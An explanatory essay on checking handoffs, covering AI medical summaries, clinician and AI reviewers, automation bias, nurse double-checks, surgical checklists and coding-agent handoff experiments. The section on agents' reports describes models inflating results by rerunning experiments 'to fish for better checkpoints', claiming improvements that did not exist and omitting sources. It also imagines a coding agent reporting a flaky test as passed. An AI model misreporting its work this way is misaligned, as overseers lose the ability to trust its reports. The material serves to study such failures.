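AI summaries of patient records increasingly come with links to the source. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool that lets a doctor click on a sentence in the summary to open the original note at the sentence that matches it best. The 46 clinicians and students who tried it rated its usability at 86 out of 100 on average. The researchers, who all hold shares in the company that makes the tool, did not measure whether it helped anyone find errors.

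The tool labels a summary sentence "verified" if a language model rates its meaning as similar enough to that of a sentence in the note. But a similar sentence may not support the summary, since "He has a history of pulmonary embolism" and "He has no history of pulmonary embolism" differ by one word and could easily score as a match. The tool also shows only one source sentence, even when the summary draws on several.

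Requiring exact quotations is a stricter test. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 medical questions and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation from published treatment guidelines. Software checked whether the quotations were genuine. Another AI model then judged whether they supported the claims, and the researchers had compared this model's judgments with people's. The results for three of the 14 models show how much performance varied.

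| Share of claims | gpt-5-mini | claude-opus-5 | claude-haiku-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a genuine quotation | 99.1% | 98.0% | 56.5% |
| At least partly supported by it | 98.9% | 97.7% | 47.0% |
| Fully supported by it | 78.3% | 37.1% | 24.9% |
| Fully supported after a search for better quotations | 92.8% | 85.1% | 38.6% |

Almost every claim by claude-opus-5 had a genuine quotation, but only 37.1% of its claims had quotations that fully supported them. A patient summary would have the same problem if it claimed "metoprolol 5 mg brought his blood pressure down" and quoted "metoprolol 5 mg given at 14:10", which shows that he received the dose but not that it lowered his blood pressure.

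The passages the model had read did support most of these claims. When the researchers searched those passages for better quotations, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The model had usually quoted too little. But a busy doctor who sees only the quotation still can't tell whether a claim is wrong or just poorly quoted. Results could be worse with patient records, which are messier than published guidelines.

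Models find the right sentences more reliably than the right phrases within them. *MAPLE* (Friedrich and Fuhr, 2026) tested eleven models on summaries of clinical trial abstracts. The best model scored 90.9 out of 100 for citing the right sentences, while scores for picking out the right phrases ranged from 66.1 to 84.5. Both missed evidence and unnecessary citations lowered the scores.

Even when a source fully supports a statement, the source itself may be wrong. The false history of "PE" was in the man's chart, so a summary could have cited it accurately. A reader can reduce this risk by following a citation back to the first entry, where "PE" clearly meant "physical examination", rather than stopping at the latest copy.

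### Looking for what the summary left out

Citations also can't reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link to click. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of a summary tool built into hospital record software, found that omissions were still the main problem with such tools and were harder to detect than invented information.

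*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* gives an example from an online discussion among doctors. A clinician received a well-written AI discharge summary that listed the drugs a patient had started. It did not explain why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers, or mention whether the patient had had a seizure that would account for an anticonvulsant. Links to the drug record would not have helped, because the clinician needed to know why the drugs were given and the record showed only which ones.

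To find omissions, someone has to start from the record and check whether each important item reached the summary. Medication reconciliation works this way. In the Montreal trial, doctors went through the patient's home drugs one at a time and could not skip any, which may be why drug omissions fell so sharply.

Software could do the same for an agent before compaction. It could list every user instruction, every failed command and every file the agent changed, then return the summary to the agent if it didn't account for every item on the list. In the shop, that list would include the rule about the live database and the load test that stopped with an error. It would include the agent's reasons for choosing one fix over another only if the agent had written them down.

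## How well people catch errors in AI-written handoffs

The usual check on an AI-written handoff is a person who reads the draft and approves it. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They overlooked missing facts about as often as wrong ones.

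Reviewers do better in some other settings. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists noticed 61.8% of missing words on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. A missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact because it makes the sentence read oddly.

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors are probably easier to catch than false sentences in an AI summary, which usually read as well as true ones. A misheard word often looks out of place, and a doctor who has just dictated a note remembers what it should say.

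### How many errors the drafts contain

An early evaluation found AI-written handoff notes slightly worse than doctors' own. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 1,600 emergency patients moving to a hospital ward. On five-point scales, the AI notes scored 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for doctors' notes. The reviewers found no critical safety risks in the AI notes.

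More recent work has concentrated on AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations. Such a note is also a handoff to whoever sees the patient next. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others. They used one AI model to search the notes for possible errors, then had that model and a second one try to refute each error, with a third settling disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes.

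Many of these errors concerned allergies and drugs. Notes from two of the three products also included physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultation was by telephone. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented names and dates that a hospital system would have filled in. Excluding those errors, the share of notes with a failure drops to 24.8%.

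Even that figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When the researchers gave the same model the same evidence but a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it upheld 79.0% of suspected errors, up from 9.3%. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 errors that the strict process had kept, but also thought that all nine rejected errors in the sample were real. Those nine came from rejected errors that the models had rated important, so they don't represent all the rejections, but they do suggest that "one in three" is not an exaggeration.

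Clinicians who check their own AI notes report fewer problems. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. The most common problem was accidental omission, reported in 18% of the rated notes, according to *One note in three*. That figure counts only the omissions they noticed. If physicians notice half of all omissions, the true figure would be about 36%.

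A company that makes an AI scribe compared two ways of checking the same AI-written notes from consultations in five countries. Clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4%. Some of the difference may be false alarms, but some is probably errors that the clinicians missed.

Human notes also contain errors. In another company's comparison, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes about the same visits. An AI draft with an error may therefore be only somewhat worse than the note it replaces, if people check it at least as carefully as they would their own work.

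### What nurses and doctors change

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest deployments. In October 2024, three hospitals in Taiwan began using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft nurses' handovers. For each patient, software collects recent vital signs, test results, scan reports and other records. The model drafts each section, and a nurse reviews and edits the draft before clicking "Confirm".

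The hospitals told the model to use only the data supplied and make no inferences. But they also asked it for comprehensive nursing recommendations, which it can't write without inferring something. The recommendations probably need the closest reading.

Over three months, nurses edited about 73% of roughly 327,000 drafts. The rate ranged from 51% to 86%, depending on the hospital, shift and month. At the largest hospital, each shift's published count of edited drafts is the same in October and November (9,717, 11,886 and 11,884). This looks like a copying mistake, though it hardly changes the overall rate.

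The nurses were clearly not approving everything automatically, but these figures don't show how many errors they removed, because Chen and colleagues did not report how often the drafts or the final versions were wrong. Nurses may have edited a draft to correct an error, add something they saw at the bedside or just change the wording, and they may have left one unedited because it was perfect or because they hadn't read it.

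Studies of what clinicians edit have the same limitation. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, drug doses and details of tests. They also turned long paragraphs into lists and moved information to other sections. Most of these edits respond to something visible in the draft, but to add a missing fact, a clinician has to remember it or look it up.

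In ordinary use, clinicians seem to rarely send AI-drafted messages to patients unedited, and many write their own instead. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a Dutch-language hospital pilot in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started 42% of them from a blank reply. Only 227 messages, about a quarter, used more than a tenth of the AI's text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and almost always edited them. But a clinician who edits a draft's wording may still miss an error such as a wrong dose.

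### Automation bias

People tend to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that this tendency, called automation bias, can cause two kinds of mistake. A night doctor might give a drug because the AI handoff recommends it, despite an allergy warning on the patient's wristband. Or the doctor might fail to repeat a heart test because the handoff doesn't mention it.

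*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
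|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without any suggestion, so the drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the help from right ones with the harm from wrong ones.

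*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 US clinicians made decisions with and without AI predictions. Wrong predictions made their treatment decisions significantly less accurate than no prediction. When the software withheld the wrong predictions, clinicians recovered some of the lost accuracy, but they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The increase in missed treatment appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice before.

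That result is a warning for tools that highlight doubtful sentences in a draft. Readers may treat every sentence without a highlight as safe.

Automation bias doesn't always show up in real work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, tested whether software could distinguish the notes of doctors who had received AI-written assessments from those of doctors who had not. The software did little better than chance. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not just adopt the AI's text. The result does count against wholesale copying, but such a test would not detect a doctor who accepted one wrong statement in 50.

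### Why a draft is harder to check than a blank form

A doctor has to find the answer to fill in a blank field, but can approve a completed one if nothing looks wrong.

In one summary tested in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the AI wrote that a doctor had decided "to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The sentence looks right because worsening control is the usual reason to raise the dose. But a clinician who read the full record found that the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. Someone filling in "reason for the change" on a blank form would have had to check the record anyway.

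A blank field on a form also shows that something is missing, whereas a well-written paragraph that omits the contingency plan has no visible gap.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI's output the harder it is to verify. It also reports that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent writing makes automation bias worse by sounding more certain than the evidence allows, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

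A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that AI drafts may give clinicians more editing to do, as reported in C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*.

### Double-checking when the answer is already known

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the original order, works out the dose, and only then compares it with the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse shows the second the syringe and says, "Five milligrams, as ordered," so the second nurse knows what to expect before checking.

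Suppose two nurses each miss 10 of every 100 wrong doses. If they work independently, both will miss about one of the 100. But if the first nurse's confidence leads the second to accept eight of the 10 doses that the first missed, those eight will reach patients. The second check still takes a nurse's time but catches only two more errors instead of nine.

In practice, double-checks are almost always primed. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors, so a hospital that counted only signatures would have wrongly concluded that the safeguard was working.

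The case for independent checks rests more on logic than on measurement. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices argues that two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. But when only one check in 100 is independent, researchers observing ordinary wards see too few independent checks to learn whether they prevent harm. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarizes an earlier systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review did not define independence or measure whether nurses checked independently.

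In the antimicrobial study, double-checked prescriptions had a 30% lower risk of missed doses. That estimate is imprecise because only 11 of the 260 double-checked prescriptions had missed doses.

Nurses have understandable reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that the hospital required two signatures but often didn't have the staff or time for two separate checks, which made the checks "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a familiar dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Doctors who copy yesterday's note forward likewise assume that it is still correct.

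*Opioid Room of Horrors* tested people in a simulation with planted hazards. Participants spotted or avoided a median of six out of eight problems, but completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check. Only 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record.

Approving an AI draft is a primed check, because the reader sees the AI's answer before looking at the evidence. At the online shop with the double charges, the engineer could make the check more independent by opening the test log first and writing down which tests ran and which failed before reading the agent's report. If the report omits the load test that stopped with an error, the engineer will easily notice by comparing it with their list. This would be practical for the two or three facts that decide whether to release a fix, though not for every line of a long report.

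### What agents leave out of reports on their own work

An agent reporting on its own work may also make the work look more successful than it was. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU hours. After adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's method brought no real improvement, though Fable reported one.

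Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

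Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports overstated how new their methods were. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, but it did not mention where the idea came from.

Owen and Bye point out that the reports weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer who compared each sentence with the logs might have approved most of them. The problem was what the reports left out, which the researchers had to examine the runs and transcripts to find. This was one difficult task, so it doesn't show how often agents overstate their results in ordinary work.

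A coding agent could make the same kind of report about the shop. If it runs an unreliable test eight times and the test passes once, "the test passed" is true but misleading. Software can prevent this by showing the log's count of runs and failures next to the claim, or by merging the log with the report as Bishop and colleagues did.

### What a second AI catches

Another AI model can check a draft without getting tired or rushed. Fox and colleagues tested how well this works by creating 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for a single error in one note, either a missing fact or a false addition or change. An AI reviewer rated each note using the transcript of the consultation. The researchers measured how often it rated the flawed note lower, where guessing would score 0.5.

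Eight versions of the reviewer scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. A reviewer from a second model family also did worse on missing facts. The physicians in the planted-error experiment were about equally poor at catching both kinds of error.

Looking up what the note says can't reveal a fact it leaves out, so the researchers had the model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one appeared in the note. They built this as a series of separate steps, and an automatic search for better prompts produced a version that did it all in one request.

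| Review method | Missing facts found in test notes | False alarms | Missing facts found in real scribe notes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General review, averaged over eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact list, checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact list, checked in one request | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The percentages are shares of notes. The "real" notes came from the three commercial scribes, and the researchers counted a flag as a false alarm if they had found nothing wrong with the note using their strict process. Some of these flags may have been correct, since a physician judged every rejected error in the sample to be genuine.

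If 154 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the rate in *One note in three*, the step-by-step method would flag about 80 of them, based on its rates for real notes. It would also flag about 190 notes with no such omission. A clinician who checked only the flagged notes would review about 270 and miss about 74 that had omissions.

The fact list doesn't explain all of the improvement. The one-request version could also reason before answering, which the general reviewers could not do. Without reasoning, the same prompt scored 0.549 on missing facts, barely better than guessing. The lead researcher also works for Composo, which evaluates AI systems, though the team has published its test notes and prompts.

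The fact list can miss added or altered facts. With the second model family, the general reviewer recognized the flawed note in all 20 pairs that had such an error, while the two step-by-step versions scored 0.575 and 0.700. A team that wants to catch both invented and omitted facts therefore needs both kinds of review. Neither handles a fact that is missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note.

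AI reviewers are more reliable when they have a specific statement to check. *One note in three* cites a study in which a model with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. Liu and colleagues used a model to judge whether a particular unsupported diagnosis had spread into a summary, and a clinician agreed with the model on 22 of 24 pairs.

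Background information also helps reviewers find errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found that an AI checker caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms when software also gave it relevant local context. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concluded that AI can't be trusted to review AI-written research papers on its own. It also found that reviewers who had the material behind the papers, as well as the papers themselves, uncovered three kinds of failure.

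However, a second AI reviewer may add little. In *One note in three*, the stricter of two model families found errors in 27.8% of a sample of notes. Adding the more lenient family as a second reviewer, with a third model to break ties, changed that figure by only one percentage point.

None of these experiments compares a fresh AI reviewer with the author rereading its own draft. A fresh reviewer should have the advantage when it can see the source record but not the author's reasoning, since Li and colleagues found that agents often abandoned a correct answer when given a full argument against it. The reviewer probably shouldn't know who wrote the draft either. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), how readily AI agents accepted a false finding depended on its supposed source. But a fresh reviewer with only the draft can judge only whether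 it sounds plausible, while the author may still have the evidence in its context window.

An AI reviewer can also influence the person who makes the final decision. If a clinician catches 30% of missing facts and an AI reviewer catches 37%, together they would catch about 56%, as long as their mistakes are independent. But a clinician who first sees "no problems found" may read less carefully and catch fewer than 30%. It would be safer for the clinician to finish reading before seeing the AI's verdict.

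## What checks cost and when they are worth it

A check costs something every time, but it only helps when there is an error to catch. Suppose each handoff has a probability d of distorting a critical item, such as a drug dose or the rule about the live database, and a check catches and corrects a share c of the distortions. The chance that the item survives n handoffs intact is then

(1 − d(1 − c))^n

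If each handoff has a 3% chance of distorting an item and nobody checks, the item has a 74% chance of surviving ten handoffs intact. With a check at each handoff that catches 80% of distortions, the chance is 94%.

### When a check pays

Let L be the loss from an uncaught error. A check is worth doing when the loss it prevents on average, d·c·L, is greater than the cost of doing it plus the average cost of its false alarms.

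Suppose the engineer at the online shop spends three minutes comparing the agent's summary with the original request. One comparison in 20 raises a false alarm that takes 15 minutes to sort out, which adds an average of 0.75 minutes and brings the total to 3.75. If the summary leaves out the rule about the live database, repairing the customer records will take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. With the same d and c, the check saves an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × 2,400 = 57.6 minutes, about 15 times as long as it takes.

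The same check isn't worth doing just to confirm which file the agent edited last. If that detail is wrong, a later session needs perhaps ten minutes to find the right file, so the check saves an average of 0.24 minutes. At these rates, an item is worth its own check only if losing it would waste more than about two and a half hours. When one reading covers several items, their savings add up.

The formula assumes that every handoff is equally risky, that errors and missed catches are independent of each other, and that corrections are always right. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose a check always misses errors in the same 20% of items, rather than missing a random 20% of errors. After ten handoffs, the average item is still about 95% likely to be intact, but for those items the figure is 74%, and repeating the check doesn't help them. Anchan and Sen (2026) allow for this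 in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* by multiplying a checker's catch rate by the chance that it doesn't share the cause of the mistake. An AI reviewer that would catch 80% of errors but shares the writer's blind spot half the time catches only 40%.

The formula also assumes that each check compares a message with the one before it, as read-back does. A comparison with the source record can catch errors from any earlier handoff. If it also catches 80% of errors, one such comparison at the end of the chain leaves about 5% of items wrong, compared with about 6% for ten checks along the way. A single check just before the agent does something irreversible may therefore be the best use of effort, if the source record still exists and the error hasn't already done damage.

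### Staff time, training and extra model calls

A telephone read-back takes about 13 seconds. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist takes longer because a whole team has to stop and go through it aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, studied video of 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen. The checklist's three parts took a median of 1.8, 0.7 and 0.7 minutes, with four, six and five people present. That is roughly 15 minutes of staff time per operation, though some people carried on with other tasks. The patient was in the room for a median of 2 hours and 41 minutes, so the checklist took about 2% of that time.

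The resources needed for training are harder to estimate. AHRQ found no study of handoff formats that reported them. The workshop and role-play in the original I-PASS program took three hours per person, so a hospital with 60 trainee doctors would need 180 hours for those alone. If it admitted 1,000 patients a year and matched the results of the nine American hospitals, it would prevent about 14 harmful events in the first year, or about one for every 13 hours of training. It would prevent none if its results matched those of the Argentine trial. Because the benefit is so uncertain, a more exact estimate of the training hours would not help the hospital much.

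For AI agents, the cost of checks is mostly extra model calls. With AgentAsk's questions, each additional correct answer on school mathematics problems cost about as much as three ordinary problems. That rose to 12 ordinary problems when Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the questioner, without special training, and to about 18 with GPT-5. GPT-5's small lead over AgentAsk was well within the reported standard deviations.

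False alarms can be the largest burden of a check. The step-by-step search for omissions would flag about 270 of every 1,000 notes, and 80 of those flags would be correct. If a clinician needs two minutes for each flagged note, the review takes about nine hours, or about seven minutes per correct flag. That time is well spent if the missing facts are allergies, but not if they are minor details of the patient's history.

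### How much work a handoff note saves

Writing a note also takes effort, and the receiver might work out the same things from the files. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much work a note saves. They started a coding agent on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with hidden tests that check whether the agent has solved them. They interrupted it after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 half-finished tasks in total.

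Another agent then took over from the same files. It received either the files alone, a full log of the earlier work, free-form notes, or structured notes with fixed fields for things like the latest test result and the remaining uncertainty. It always had the original request and an instruction to verify what it was told about the earlier work. The first agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, and its successors ran on that model, Gemma or Devstral, all fairly small open models. An "event" in the table is an action by the agent or a result from one of its tools.

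| Successor | What it received | Median events | Median prompt tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files alone | 99 | 1,630,000 | 46.4% |
| | Full log | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| | Free notes | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| | Structured notes | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Files alone | 49 | 738,000 | 42.5% |
| | Full log | 21 | 300,000 | 49.2% |
| | Free notes | 33 | 319,000 | 44.2% |
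| | Structured notes | 39 | 317,000 | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Files alone | 175 | 3,940,000 | 34.3% |
| | Full log | 73 | 1,660,000 | 49.2% |
| | Free notes | 123 | 2,300,000 | 43.6% |
| | Structured notes | 125 | 2,300,000 | 44.8% |

Agents with a log or notes needed 20% to 59% fewer events and 42% to 63% fewer prompt tokens than agents with the files alone, based on medians. When KC and Budathoki paired runs that started from the same handoff point, the reductions in events were smaller. For Gemma with structured notes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 18%, so the reduction could be very small. The general pattern held when they repeated some of the runs and when Gemma or Devstral did the first part of the work.

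The effect on success was less consistent. The full log significantly increased the number of tasks solved for all three successors, but notes did so only for Devstral. Much of Devstral's improvement came from not breaking code that was already correct. The code was correct at 61 of the handoff points, although the successor wasn't told this. Devstral broke 14 of these solutions with the files alone and one with free notes. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks that Devstral solved with free notes.

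Notes also helped Devstral after a failed test, raising the share of tasks it solved from 19% with the files alone to 39% with free notes. The files show what the first agent changed, but not which test had failed or why the agent made the change.

Structured notes had no consistent advantage over free-form ones. Successors needed slightly more events with structured notes, and the shares of tasks solved differed by little more than one percentage point. A team that adopts a template like the six-field one shouldn't expect the receiver to work faster than with good free-form notes. This experiment didn't measure whether the template helped the sender notice gaps.

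The token counts leave out the tokens used to write the notes, but a rough estimate suggests that this number was small. The median opening prompt was about 80,000 characters longer with a full log than with files alone, so the note's author had perhaps 20,000 tokens to read, and the model could write at most 1,600 tokens per call. Even for Gemma, which saved the least, free notes cut the median token count by about 419,000. At that rate, writing notes would save about as many tokens as it used even if another agent took over only one time in 20.

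### How checks turn into box-ticking

A check can catch errors only if people do it, and hospital records are a poor guide to whether they do. In the Copenhagen operations, the electronic records showed 89% of the surgical checklist's items as completed, but on the videos Møller and colleagues saw the teams complete only 47%. No team completed more than 72%. The records showed a final check in 93% of operations, but the teams did one in 80%.

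The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so they may have missed some silent checks. But the checklist is meant to make sure the whole team has the information, which a silent check doesn't do. The staff had also agreed to be recorded, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Suppose a handoff check would catch 80% of errors if people always did it, but they do it only 47% of the time. If each handoff has a 3% risk of error before checking, an item has an 83% chance of getting through ten handoffs intact. A manager who trusted records showing that the check was done 89% of the time would expect 92%.

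Other studies found similar gaps. Colorado hospitals reported that the surgical safety checklist was standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) found that compliance fell short when trained staff observed 854 operations at ten hospitals. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found a checklist in 93% of patients' charts, but only 22% of the checklists had every item ticked.

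People probably stop doing checks carefully partly because the checks seldom find anything. If 3% of handoffs distort an item and the check catches 80% of the distortions, it finds an error about once in 42 attempts. The other 41 times, someone who ticks the box without looking gets the same result in less time. In Copenhagen, one nurse also fills in the whole checklist on a computer, including the surgeon's and the anesthesia team's items, and may assume that a colleague has dealt with those. But in 14 of the 45 operations, the first part of the record had many gaps, mostly in the anesthesia items, so the nurses didn't tick everything automatically.

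It is less clear how much this decay harms patients. Early evaluations of the checklist were very positive, and *Surgical checklists*, a 2013 paper, cites a 47% fall in deaths after major surgery. But Urbach and colleagues (2014), one of 25 studies in the review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found no significant benefit in Ontario. Another study in the review, of 6,935 American patients, found almost no change in deaths (0.9% before the checklist and 1.0% after), although infections after colorectal surgery fell by half. In Scotland, however, deaths after surgery had a relative fall of 36.6%, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Non-surgical patients saw no such improvement, but Scottish hospitals had introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety program, which could also explain the difference.

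Poor use of the checklist might explain disappointing results such as Ontario's. A study by van Klei and colleagues, cited in the comparison of day and night shifts, found that the odds of death fell by 56% when staff completed the checklist but did not fall when they left it incomplete. However, teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die, so the lower odds of death may be partly due to calmer operations.

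A hospital or software team that wants to know how often its checks catch errors could occasionally plant a harmless one and see whether anyone notices. It could also drop the items whose removal would do little harm, so that people have less to fill in. The comparison of day and night shifts suggests that staff often skip the last part of the surgical checklist because nothing in the operation clearly triggers it. For a coding agent, software could run the check whenever the agent tries to release a fix, and could have the agent report the number of failed tests instead of the word "verified".

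### Whether to hand over at all

The simplest way to avoid a handoff error is to let the same person finish the work. Anesthesia is a good test of this because one anesthetist sometimes replaces another during an operation. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 14 studies of more than a million patients. They found a 44% higher risk of death or serious complications in hospital among patients whose anesthetist had changed (95% confidence interval 23% to 69%).

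Thirteen of the 14 studies were observational, and operations with handovers differ from other operations in more than the handover itself. In a group of 313,066 patients in Ontario, operations with a complete handover lasted a median of 275 minutes, compared with 180 for the others, and 42% of them were urgent, compared with 27%. Among patients with a handover, 44% died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, as did 29% of other patients. Adjusting for duration, urgency and other recorded differences cut the gap from 14 percentage points to 7. Some of the remaining gap may come from unrecorded factors, such as an operation that was already going badly.

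In the randomized trial, Meersch and colleagues assigned 1,772 patients in Germany to have a handover or not. According to Zou and colleagues, the odds of death, readmission or serious complications within 30 days were instead 11% lower with a handover, but the confidence interval ran from 28% lower to 10% higher. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a small harm, but an increase near 44% is unlikely. Although it contributed only 0.2% of the patients, the trial is better evidence than the 13 other studies of what would happen if a hospital banned handovers.

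The observational studies don't agree with each other either. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* linked handovers to a higher risk of death among 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, found no link to complications in 12,111 operations. They suggested that earlier results differed partly because of how researchers had adjusted for patients' other illnesses and the time of day.

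One study in the review also looked at short breaks, after which the original anesthetist returns. Patients whose anesthetist took a break had about 7% lower odds of a bad outcome. A break involves two brief handovers, so if every handover were dangerous, these patients should have done worse. The rest may have helped, or the substitute may have noticed something. Anesthetists are probably also less likely to take a break when a patient is unstable, which could also explain the difference.

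### Attention cost and handoff cost

AI agents often make more mistakes as their context fills up, even though they don't get tired. Anchan and Sen call this loss of accuracy the "attention tax" and call the information lost in a handoff the "handoff tax". If an agent's accuracy falls as its context fills, a handoff becomes worthwhile once the task is long enough; otherwise, a handoff could only do harm.

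In the simplest version of their model, the agent's failure rate rises by a fixed amount a at each step. A fresh agent starts again at a low rate, but each handoff adds a cost h, and reading the note adds a small cost b. Over a task of T steps, an agent that keeps going has an average extra failure rate of aT/2 − b compared with a chain of agents that hand over after every step. Handing over is therefore better when

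aT/2 > h + b

The model measures failure as −log(1 − failure probability) so that the values for individual steps can be added. For small probabilities, this nearly equals the failure probability. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 0.002, h = 0.02 and b = 0.0015, handing over is worthwhile on tasks of 22 steps or more.

Handing over after every step is usually too often. If each agent does m steps, the attention overhead per step is about am/2 and the handoff overhead per step is h/m. On a long task, the total is lowest when m = √(2h/a), or about 4.5 steps with these values. Better notes reduce h, which makes more frequent handoffs worthwhile.

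To test the model, Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, keep a running account balance over a series of transactions. Some transactions referred back to earlier ones only by number. Either one agent did the whole series, or a new agent took over with a short note after every five transactions.

| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, with handoffs |
|---|---|---|
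| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent failed on 2.7% of transactions when its context held under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. At 100 transactions, it also read ten times as many tokens as the handoff setup because it reread its whole history each time. The model had predicted that handoffs would do better from about ten transactions, but the researchers tested no runs shorter than 20, so they didn't confirm that threshold. They also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete.

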